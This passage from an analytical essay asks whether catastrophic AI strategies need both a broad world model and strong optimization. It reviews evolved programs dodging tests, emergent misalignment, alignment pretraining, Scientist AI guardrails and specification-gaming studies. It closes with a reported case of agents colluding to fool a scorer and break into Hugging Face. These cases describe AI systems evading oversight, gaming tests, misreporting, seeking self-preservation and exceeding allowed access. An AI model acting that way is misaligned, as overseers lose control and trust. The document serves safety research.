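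*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects many surprises of this kind. In one, Charles Ofria was studying populations of computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The population got faster anyway. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test did not detect their faster copying.

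Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. The programs evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the main environment. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

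The process rewarded programs for surviving the test and then leaving many copies. The result resembles a catastrophic strategy much more than the radio does, since the programs evaded a correction by appearing harmless to Ofria. They had no model of him, and they got past two versions of the test. But each adaptation took many generations in which mutants failed and disappeared. The programs could not prepare for a test they had never encountered, so Ofria could defeat a working trick by changing the rules once. Whoever runs the test has the advantage as long as they can change it faster than selection can adapt.

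Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, sometimes faster than chemists can find new ones, and spread all over the world without knowing anything about chemists. This may be the best real example of strong selection causing lasting harm without understanding. It isn't a catastrophic strategy by the definition used here, because the bacteria aren't using resistance as a means to a goal. But someone who thinks evolution's selection for survival is close enough to a goal would have a fairly good argument that systems that can copy themselves and spread don't need broad knowledge.

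The simulated hand comes from OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to the desired behavior. A model learned to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learner adjusted the robot's behavior to get high predicted ratings. When the task was to grasp an object, the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

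Training rewarded the hand for what looked right to human judges from a single camera angle, and it fooled them, presumably without representing either the judges or the camera. Stronger optimization of the same kind would find more such tricks, since any mistake the judges tend to make can be exploited to raise the score. This makes the hand a more worrying precedent than the radio. But each trick would exploit a mistake the judges had made during training. If a judge walked around to the other side of the table, the hand would have no way to work out what to do.

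### How far trial and error can go

All three processes found their tricks because they could fail many times without being set back and were rewarded for partial successes. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, and only the complete sequence earns a reward. There are 10²⁰ sequences, so a process that tries a million per second would take about three million years to try them all. If each correct step earns its own small reward, the process needs at most 200 trials. Blind selection can therefore build up a long sequence of harmful steps if each step is rewarded, but it is very unlikely to find a plan that is rewarded only at the end.

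Taking over a data center against its operators' will looks like a plan that is rewarded only at the end. A half-finished attempt gains little, and the operators will probably notice it and fix the weakness, so the system doesn't get millions of tries. A world model helps because the system can try out the steps in its predictions, where failures have no consequences and nobody sees them. This supports the knowledge premise for sudden takeovers, but it is much less reassuring about harms that build up gradually and are rewarded at every step, as when a recommender gains a little each week by making its viewers slightly more predictable.

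In financial markets, a few simple actions can also have large effects. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. This was an accident, not a strategy, but it shows how much damage a program can do just by buying and selling. A program that learns from its profits might find that placing large orders and canceling them moves the price in its favor. It would then be making money by misleading other traders without knowing that traders exist.

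Regulators could still notice the pattern, and the firm could switch the program off. The program might by chance have learned behavior that makes this less likely, such as keeping its orders small on days when people check them. But like Ofria's programs, it could learn this only from checks it had already been through. To evade a new kind of investigation, it would need some model of what investigators look for, or a lot of luck.

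### Drexler on optimization as a constraint

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a stronger search to produce more dangerous plans. Drexler argues that for some tasks it has the opposite effect. Engineers who optimize a vehicle for one purpose remove whatever doesn't serve it, which is why a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. Abilities in an AI system take up computing resources and training time, so Drexler expects that developers who optimize a system for one task and penalize its use of resources will end up with a system that lacks most other abilities.

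The argument is easiest to follow as a score:

Score = quality of the translation − c · resources used

Suppose that 5% of a translation network is a part that plans vehicle routes and does nothing to improve translations. The best possible system leaves this part out if there is any penalty c above zero for the resources it uses, while a weak optimizer might leave it in. Stronger optimization therefore makes it more certain that the extra ability is removed. The same applies to perverse plans, since generating them also takes computing time. Drexler concludes that the components of such a system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

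Drexler's conditions are that the goal is bounded in space, time and subject matter, and that the score includes a penalty for using resources and for unintended effects on people. Developers can set the charge for computing above its market price if they want a system that uses less of it. He also argues that a system will lack any information that is missing from its inputs in both training and use. For example, a system that knows physics but no language can't work out the contents of a Wikipedia article.

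Some neural networks are already trained with a penalty of this kind. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes networks that determine how many steps of computation to use on a problem. If developers train such a network only to reduce its errors, it will use as many steps as possible on every problem, so they also penalize each step. The essay's example fits both positions on a small scale. Bostrom would expect the network to use all the computing time available when there is no penalty, and Drexler would expect a penalty to be enough to stop it.

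However, optimization removes only the abilities that don't help the score, and a harmful ability may help it. The hand's trick of hovering in front of the camera raised its ratings and is probably easier to learn than grasping, so penalizing resource use would favor cheating even more. Penalties also work only on resource use that developers measure. If they penalize a system only for time on the company's own servers, it can use someone else's without penalty.

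Drexler's remedy is to penalize unintended effects on people. Developers need a way to recognize those effects, so he proposes models trained to predict what people would approve of. Ideally, these models would have general knowledge of the world and could reason about causes and how people might react. The narrow system would then be safe partly because a system with broad knowledge monitors it. This is consistent with his view that broad knowledge can be safe, but it means that a strong, narrow optimizer isn't automatically harmless on its own.

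### General models adapted to narrow tasks

In 2019, Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle path. Large language models now do both. They don't refute his calculation, but they show that developers often face a different one. Suppose a company wants systems for 1,000 tasks. With invented prices, 1,000 specialized systems at $1 million each would cost $1 billion, while one general model might cost $300 million plus $100,000 to adapt it to each task, or $400 million in total. A company that cares about costs then chooses the general model, and its translator can also plan routes.

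A developer who adapts a general model to translate also starts with a system that already has other abilities. If the score doesn't penalize size, removing the model's knowledge of chemistry or politics doesn't improve the score. Drexler's conclusion holds best for systems that developers optimize from the start for a single task, such as chess engines. It also applies when someone trains a small, cheap model to copy one skill of a large one.

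In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that his report had been written with specialized systems in mind, whereas language models had shown that a single general technology could provide many services. He thought his main idea still held, because developers still give these models focused roles through further training and instructions, and economic pressure still favors smaller, faster models. But he added that demand grows as models become more capable, so more copies run and use more resources, and that competition among AI systems can favor agent-like tendencies. He also worried that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily try to act like the worst of them.

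A system that lacks a dangerous ability is safer than one that has the ability but doesn't use it in its current role. A chess engine has no concept of an operator, so no instruction or mistake can lead it to deceive one. A language model set up to translate contracts does have that concept, even if it never uses it in that job, so its safety depends on its role.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes nearly the opposite view to Drexler's. It argues that as developers train AIs to be more effective, the AIs tend to become more driven and behave more like agents. Its examples include an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test and another that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Both models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before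 anyone trained them to complete tasks, so they may show what stronger optimization does to a system with broad knowledge, but not what it would do to a narrow one.

### Whether deception needs a model of the overseer

The radio, the copying programs and the hand had no model of the people they misled. If planned deception does require such a model, even an extremely strong system could not plan a deception without information about people. Several researchers have described how such a system might come about.

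Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes using advanced AI to shrink a learning system to the smallest description that can still learn. Facts about the world would mostly drop out, because they are easy to teach later and take up space. The vocabulary of Chinese or English, for example, has to be stored because it can't be worked out from general principles. Trainers would then teach separate copies one specialty each, such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft, and leave out language and politics. The proposal applies the knowledge premise. Specific plans for acting on the outside world need specific facts, so the shrinking would tend to remove any such plans too.

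Drexler admits that a system may infer more than its trainers meant to teach it, and that it may be extremely hard to judge how much when it is given samples of everyday knowledge. A request to design a cockpit, for instance, contains clues about the size of human bodies and the reach of human arms. Trainers can limit this by resetting the system to a saved copy after each task, so that it doesn't accumulate clues across tasks.

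In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give a different reason to keep people out of a system's model. They imagine asking a powerful AI to design a city's transit system. The designs look good and come with convincing arguments. If the AI has no model of people, their approval is independent evidence that the designs are good. If it has one, it may have fitted the designs to what people approve of, so their approval is weaker evidence.

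The hand shows a limit to this reasoning. It had almost no model of people, yet its judges' approval still meant little because the training had selected for that approval. Each choice between two clips gives the learner at most one bit of information about the judge. In the same project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, or at most 900 bits. That is enough to find a blind spot in someone's eyesight, but far too little to learn their working hours or what excuses they would accept. So removing knowledge of people would help only if the training didn't also target people's approval.

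Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "STEM AI", a system that developers would train only on mathematics, science and engineering, in the hope that it never learns enough about people to deceive them. It would be no use for jobs that involve understanding people, such as negotiation or management, but it might still be superhuman at designing materials or machines.

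Such a system may not need knowledge of people to plan a deception. It needs to represent that something will check its behavior, what the check will detect and what will happen as a result. A system that designs computer hardware might learn a great deal about logs, monitors and automatic shutdowns, and it could then treat its oversight as a mechanism that stops a process when some number gets too high. If the process mattered to its goal, keeping the number low would be an ordinary engineering problem. A theorem prover trained only on formal mathematics would have no model of its oversight, however strong its search was.

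The hardware designer could evade the monitor, but its operators might still notice that something was wrong and, for example, ask a colleague, unplug the machine or call the manufacturer. A system that modeled its overseers only as a number and a threshold would have no plan for these responses.

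## Whether broad knowledge is enough without strong optimization

Unlike the hardware designer, a language model has learned from text what operators do when they suspect that something is wrong, and how employees, spies and swindlers have fooled the people in charge. Those who think broad knowledge is enough expect such a model to be dangerous even if it never searches hard for a plan.

### Knowledge without a matching goal

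Drexler uses machine translation as a counterexample. Translating well takes knowledge of human motives for a novel, sport for a match report, and chemistry for a chemistry textbook. Developers can't easily divide this knowledge between modules, because a module that translates chemistry textbooks works better if it can use what another module learned from mathematics. Google trained a single network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, with no more parameters than its system for one pair. The network's representations of sentences with the same meaning were similar whatever language they came from. Drexler takes this as a sign that the network represents meaning largely independently of any one language.

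A translation system with broad knowledge still only turns one piece of text into another. Its training examples, scoring and resource limits were enough to define the task without a formal definition of translation. Drexler expects broad knowledge to be equally harmless in tasks from driving cars to planning a city's transport, though he leaves open how many tasks are like this. But he thinks the risks could be enormous if autonomous corporations applied the same understanding to unconstrained profit maximization.

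The profit maximizer has a wider goal than the translator and also has to search for whatever makes money, so we can't tell from Drexler's comparison which difference makes it dangerous.

Translation is also an unusually constrained use of knowledge, because the original text determines almost everything in the output. If a model faithfully translates a blackmail letter, the threats come from the blackmailer, whereas a model that continues a text has to supply the content itself.

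### The imitation argument

The case for thinking that broad knowledge is enough has three steps:

1. To predict human writing well, a model has to learn how people pursue goals, including how they scheme and deceive.
2. A prompt or a little further training can make the model continue a text as a schemer would.
3. If a program turns the model's words into actions, the scheme takes place, although the model has only imitated a schemer and has not compared plans.

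*Simulators*, a 2022 Alignment Forum essay, gives an influential version of this picture. It compares a text predictor to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks and don't share anyone's aims. The essay calls the predictor a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. If a prompt describes a desperate smuggler, for example, the model can work out whom the smuggler should bribe and how to get a visa, even if no text in its training data describes that journey.

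The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" extends Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of its own ability. A better predictor will also imitate an incompetent agent's mistakes more accurately.

According to *Simulators*, there is no reason to expect the predictor itself to develop instrumental goals. During this kind of training, the model predicts the next word of existing texts and is never rewarded for what follows from words it wrote itself, so training doesn't encourage it to make future texts easier to predict or to avoid being switched off. A character may want to survive, but the model will write the character's death just as readily. It will also write a proud villain's downfall through an oversight, because stories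 often end that way.

Some selection can still take place outside the model. Suppose a model would continue a certain conversation as a schemer one time in a thousand. A user who finds a prompt that raises this to one time in two has supplied about 9 bits of selection, because the behavior is now 500 times as likely. The model hasn't searched any harder, but the user may have tried many prompts. Even without this selection, a million such conversations would produce about a thousand schemers.

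Imitation could also explain some misbehavior that does not seem to help AI systems reach the goal their users gave them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of systems that break safety rules to protect other AIs. A system that searched only for the best way to reach its goal would have no reason to take that risk, but one that had picked up human loyalties from human writing might.

### Narrow training with broad effects

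Jan Betley and colleagues found that a little further training can change a model's behavior far more widely than intended. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialized dataset, in this case only insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It gave advice that could have killed the user, recommended violence and argued for getting rid of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

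Domingues and colleagues tested how general the effect is by fine-tuning eight models that anyone can download on 13 datasets known to cause it, such as collections of bad advice. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. They gave the models 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and excluded items from the domain of the fine-tuning. Two other language models graded the answers.

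Their measure compares how often a model misbehaves before fine-tuning (r) and after it (r′):

Shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. If a model that deceived half the time began deceiving 70% of the time, its shift would be 0.4, because its rate would have risen by 20 of the possible 50 percentage points.

The average shift across behaviors and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Mistral's Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Shifts in the controls stayed near zero, so the bad answers in the training data caused the change, not the prompts or the fine-tuning itself. Deception rose clearly in seven of the eight models, but it was already common before fine-tuning, with rates between 46% and 70%.

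Some of Ministral's apparent misbehavior could be incompetence rather than misalignment, since it also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability and gave many more incoherent answers. Fine-tuning may have had so little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because the method changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. The group also trained each combination only once, so it's unclear how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

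Other studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Each model produced 1,344 answers to questions outside its training domain. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication in which only two of 12 models became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs, and another study with rates well under 1%. The measured rate also depends on the questions. Domingues and colleagues' models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions from the original work, though they had become more discriminatory on the larger test.

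If the imitation argument is right, the fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already knew how to play. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some evidence for this. A pretrained model's internal activity on a test question helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be after the narrow fine-tuning, so something present beforehand seems to influence the result. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open and list rival explanations, including that models infer a harmful intention from the training examples or that the cause lies in the training process.

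### What models learn from writing about AI

Fine-tuning experiments usually start with models that companies have already trained to be helpful, but *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied base models, which have learned only to predict text. The group trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying what the training text said about AI. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about evil machines and similar characters. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

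The group then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action would help achieve many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the bad action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but none were written for the textbook-based questions.

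| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would produce the bad option half of the time, so 45% on its own is weak evidence of a tendency to seek power. The differences between the four models are better evidence. All four had the same design and learned only to predict text, but how often they chose self-preservation depended on their training text. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It fits the imitation argument, because a model can favor the actions that Bostrom and Omohundro predicted just because its training text describes AI systems acting this way, even if those actions serve no goal of the model's.

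But more knowledge of scheming doesn't always lead to more scheming. After the group trained all four models to be helpful and safe, the model that had read extra stories about bad AI chose the bad option less often than the one that had read ordinary text. The group suggests that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

Changing the stories about AI in the training data did not prevent emergent misalignment either. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data made all the models broadly misaligned, even the one that had behaved best beforehand. The imitation argument could still explain this result, because the training data excluded text about AI and evil nonhumans but still included plenty of human criminals for the models to imitate.

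### How much optimization had already taken place

None of these models came from a weak optimization process. Training each of Tice and colleagues' base models on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) took roughly 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. But this training optimized only for predicting text and never rewarded a model for getting more resources or staying switched on.

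Domingues and colleagues started with models whose developers had also trained them to follow instructions, possibly with rewards for answers that people liked. The team's own fine-tuning was much lighter, with only one pass through each dataset. It trained the model to reproduce the answers, whereas reinforcement learning would have rewarded the model for what the answers achieved.

These experiments therefore support the imitation argument only if what counts is search by the finished model. Picking a harmful answer from two options, or writing one in reply to a question, doesn't seem to require much search.

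### From a harmful answer to a lasting strategy

Giving a harmful answer requires much less ability than carrying out a catastrophic strategy. Tice and colleagues point out that their test measures tendencies rather than the ability to act on them. Their models were too small for long tasks with software tools, or for behaviors such as pretending to be aligned during training. Taking over a company's servers and keeping its operators out could require hundreds of steps that all depend on how those particular machines and people respond.

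Small errors add up over many steps. If an imitator gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 100 steps about 0.6% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. To do much better, it has to notice and correct its mistakes. Human writing includes many examples of people doing this, so a good imitator might do it too.

Written accounts also leave out most of what happened. A newspaper story about a fraud doesn't include every email the fraudster sent, and it describes a different company from the one the model is dealing with. The model would have to work out what a competent fraudster would do in the new situation. Chess is a simpler example. A model can memorize the opening moves of famous games, but to predict a grandmaster's moves in positions that nobody has played before, it has to find moves about as good as the grandmaster's.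 That is strong optimization if we measure optimization by how few of the available moves are as good as the ones the model finds, whether or not the network searches through moves internally.

The imitation argument therefore works best for isolated harmful acts and clumsy schemes. A model that can imitate an excellent schemer in new situations has strong optimization as well as broad knowledge, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that catastrophic strategies require both. This is not very reassuring, because developers who train a model only to predict text may still end up with one that plans well whenever a prompt calls for a planner.

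Imitators may also be able to outperform the people they learned from. *Simulators* mentions the Decision Transformer, which learned from random behavior and still matched the best methods for learning from recorded data. Suppose 1,000 people wander through a maze at random and one happens to reach the exit in ten steps. A model trained on all of their routes, each labeled with its length, could reproduce the short route when asked for a ten-step solution. The request selects one route out of 1,000, which is about 10 bits of optimization, although none of the walkers was trying to be quick.

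A lasting strategy also needs a stable goal. *Simulators* describes the characters in a model's text as short-lived, since a change of scene can replace one with another. But a program can feed the model's output back to it as the next prompt, and the essay reports processes in GPT-3 that remained continuous over hundreds of pages. A goal can therefore persist in the text even if the model has no lasting goal of its own. For example, an AI agent could write in its notes that the operators must not find its backup copy, and each later step would start from that note.

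A catastrophic strategy might not need to be brilliant. In their 2025 proposal for safer AI, Bengio and colleagues worry about a general agent that has learned its goals only by imitating humans, including ordinary self-preservation and moral flaws. It could run many copies of itself, which could exchange information much faster than people can. This would make up for some clumsiness, though the copies would have to keep to the same plan, and the agent would need enough reach to carry it out.

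When a model deceives someone over a long task, its behavior may not reveal whether it imitated a strategy or worked one out. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a replication of a published deception experiment, with added conditions intended to separate possible causes. Even when models deceived without special encouragement, the strategy could have come from pretraining. The experiments also did not rule out that models can devise deceptive strategies themselves.

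### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act in the world, all together, and they propose building an AI that has the intelligence but no goals. Their Scientist AI would have a world model, which produces theories to explain data, and a separate inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would learn to explain what people do instead of imitating what they write, as a language model does.

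*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design in more detail. Software would label the data before training to separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from claims that somebody made. Suppose the data includes a letter in which a swindler promises a client that her savings are safe. A language model learns to write such letters, whereas the Scientist AI would learn that the swindler wrote this one and estimate separately whether the savings were safe. The swindler's wish for money would help to explain the letter, but the system would have no reason to adopt that wish. The paper sets out requirements for this labeling but does not provide a finished method.

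Training would also never reward the predictor for what its answers cause, because it would use a fixed dataset and the developers would not choose between versions based on what happened after deployment. *Simulators* similarly argues that a text predictor gets no reward for making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary language models fall short of this ideal because they imitate human drives and because later training rewards them for pleasing people.

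A dangerous predictor could still arise by accident. The group argues that this is unlikely, because a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many different questions, consistently enough to keep a harmful plan going. They prove a bound under stated assumptions:

Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favors some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented. The group argues that both quantities should be small but has not measured them.

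A predictor's coordinated mistakes may not be as rare as they look. Suppose a predictor has to make 20 particular mistakes to cause a catastrophe, each with a probability of 1%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single change inside the network could cause all of them, the chance is at least the probability of that change. Emergent misalignment suggests that such a change may be possible, because fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer often makes several other kinds of behavior worse. Bengio and colleagues could reply that their predictor would not learn to play characters, so there would be no harmful character for fine-tuning to strengthen. Testing this reply would require a working version of the system.

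### When someone else supplies the search

A predictor without goals can still be part of a system that has them. Suppose a short program lists 1,000 ways to make money, uses the predictor to estimate the profit from each, and carries out the best one. The program adds only about 10 bits of optimization, but together they form the kind of unconstrained profit maximizer that worried Drexler. The predictor could even supply the plans, by predicting what a brilliant investor would suggest.

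Bengio and colleagues accept that people will want systems that act. They propose putting the goal-seeking part in ordinary program code that people can inspect, and using the predictor as a guardrail that checks each action. The predictor would estimate how much an action raises the odds of specified harms compared with doing nothing, and the system would block the action if the increase exceeded a set limit. For example, an action that raised the probability of a serious accident from 1% to 3% would roughly triple the odds. The same check could apply to answers, since they can also lead to harm.

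The group acknowledges that its safety argument covers only dangers that arise within the predictor, not deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built around it, or interactions among several predictors. Someone with a copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail and keep the rest. *AI Safety* therefore recommends combining a Scientist AI with independent checks and controls on the whole system.

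This answer fits the joint-necessity claim, since the predictor becomes dangerous when something adds search to its knowledge. But the search can be very simple. A program that tried plans blindly would rarely find a long one that brings no benefit until the end. If a predictor can judge which next step is most promising, the program can build the plan one step at a time. The guardrail could refuse any of the program's questions, as long as the person running the program has left it in place.

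## Experiments and incidents that vary one factor

Nobody can test Bengio and colleagues' predictor with and without a search attached, because no working version exists. Existing systems allow rougher comparisons. If two systems have the same goal and tools and differ only in what they know or only in how strongly they search, that difference should explain any difference in their behavior. Real comparisons never hold everything else fixed, and the misbehavior they cover is much smaller in scale than a catastrophic strategy.

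Comparing language models with chess engines doesn't isolate the effect of wider knowledge and reach. These seem to explain why some language models have cheated by tampering with the game's files and chess engines haven't, but the two kinds of system also differ in design and training. The language model is also usually losing, and a losing player has more to gain by cheating than a winning one, regardless of what either knows.

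### Less knowledge, same training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) varied language models' knowledge and kept almost everything else the same. They trained several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a long list. The strict version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage to put harmless documents back. Every model still trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models' training repeated a little of the remaining text.

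The group then gave the models a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25%. The group had trained the unfiltered model until it reached 50%. The filtered models did badly on this test but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. When the group trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, they resisted relearning the knowledge more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training.

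Developers can therefore remove knowledge of a topic without making a model weaker in general. But O'Brien and colleagues measured only what the models could do, and only with single questions. They skipped the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot or an agent, so their models had no tasks to pursue and no tools to use. A low score shows that a model lacks certain facts, but not whether it would seek resources or deceive anyone if it had a reason to.

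The missing facts were also the wrong kind for testing the knowledge premise, which is about people, machines and institutions. A model trained without text about viruses may still have learned a lot about passwords and managers. Tice and colleagues came closer with their model trained on little text about AI, which was less likely to choose actions such as avoiding shutdown than the one trained on ordinary text. But their filter had removed both facts about AI and stories of AI systems behaving badly, so the difference could reflect less knowledge, fewer examples to imitate, or both.

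O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered text could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. An agent's breadth of knowledge therefore depends partly on what information it can access. Even if developers removed every document about payroll software from the training text, an agent with internet access could read the manual.

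### More optimization, similar knowledge

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022, since updated) mentions two early findings about training. In one study, language models played a variety of text-based social games, and those tuned to maximize the game's score took the most power-seeking actions. In another, larger models and models with more training on human feedback gave more answers expressing a desire to gain resources and avoid changes to their goals. Size mostly adds knowledge and feedback training adds optimization, so the second study varied something close to each factor. But a model can give such answers just by imitating its training text.

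Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked at what models do. Specification gaming means taking an action that developers or users didn't intend but that scores highly on the test. The chess demonstration covered a single toy setting, so the group built eight settings, including these:

- A model has to complete several written tasks, but one task file is empty. The model knows that the check only looks for an answer in the right format to every task. It games the test if it makes up an answer without mentioning the missing file.
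- A sales assistant hasn't reached its quota on the last day of the quarter, and the genuine sales aren't enough. It games the test if it reaches the quota by logging invalid ones.
- A programmer has to pass a set of automatic tests, one of which demands a wrong result. It games the test if its code passes them all.
- An email assistant decides which emails its user should read. One of them, from a colleague, recommends replacing the assistant with a better one.

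The email setting is the closest to Bostrom's instrumental goal of staying in existence. As a control, the researchers used a similar email about replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace messaging program. They took the rate at which the model hid the email about itself and subtracted the rate at which it hid the Slack email. They counted negative differences as zero, so a model with no preference would still tend to score slightly above zero. The email setting was not among the three in which models gamed the test most often.

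To isolate the effect of training, the group compared four pairs of models that anyone can download. In each pair, developers had made the later model by training the earlier one with reinforcement learning to improve its step-by-step reasoning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems. The later model gamed the tests more often in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. If the earlier model had gamed them 10% of the time, the later one would have done so between 13% and 27% of the time. The smallest increase came from the pair in which the earlier model had already trained on the output of two reasoning models, so it may have picked up some of their habits. In the other three pairs, the increase was at least 56%.

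This is the best evidence here that optimization matters when knowledge is roughly constant, because the models in each pair share most of their training. The first of its two weaknesses is that some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. If only 40% of runs reach the point where cheating is possible, and half of those cheat, the measured rate is 20%. If further training gets 80% of runs to that point and half of those still cheat, the rate doubles to 40%, although the models are no more willing to cheat.

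The other weakness is that reinforcement learning may have made the models more inclined to cheat rather than better at search. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, and programming problems were a large part of the training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's view that one of its models learned to write code that worked only for the test cases partly because training had rewarded it for doing so. They also cite 2025 work in which rewarding such exploits led to worse behavior elsewhere, including sabotage of code and oversight. They can't tell how much of their result comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning it produced.

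Varying how long a trained model thinks is a better way to isolate search by the system itself, because the network stays the same. The group did this with six models, giving some of them about 2,500 tokens of reasoning in one condition and 16,000 in the other. All six gamed the tests more often when they reasoned for longer, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also cheated less with longer reasoning in at least one setting. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning.

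The training made a clear difference, while extra thinking had a small and uneven effect. Perhaps this kind of cheating comes mostly from learned habits. But the researchers deliberately designed exploits that are easy to carry out, so that weaker models could use them too, and a model doesn't need 16,000 tokens to think of making up a summary. None of the eight settings involves a long task, and longer search could matter much more for a plan with hundreds of steps.

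### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into one target program through one specified flaw and return a code as proof, so the assigned goal was very narrow. The agents' knowledge was broad, covering software, networks and how researchers publish benchmarks, and they had been trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Some had enough budget to keep working for days.

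*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, is an outside account of what the agents were trying to do. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in shared software. About 1,200 agents did so, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

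Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct codes without doing the tasks, but they didn't submit them. They believed, largely from reading the published ExploitGym paper, that the scorer would also examine their records and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't running, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

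The agents' mistaken belief about the scoring complicates the premise that catastrophic strategies require a broad world model. The agents needed a fairly rich world model to read a paper, infer a checker from it and plan around the checker. But a more accurate one would have led to less harm, since an agent that knew how the scoring worked could have cheated quietly and stopped. An agent that had never read the paper could have done the same. More knowledge made a larger plan possible, and the plan seemed necessary to the agents because part of that knowledge was false.

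METR sorted the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
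| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for around 60 of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for roughly 30. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI puts more weight on the attempt to find or steal solutions. The two accounts may differ partly because the records are ambiguous. METR had to leave most of the sorting to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These copies made mistakes, and METR did not have time to check their labels closely.

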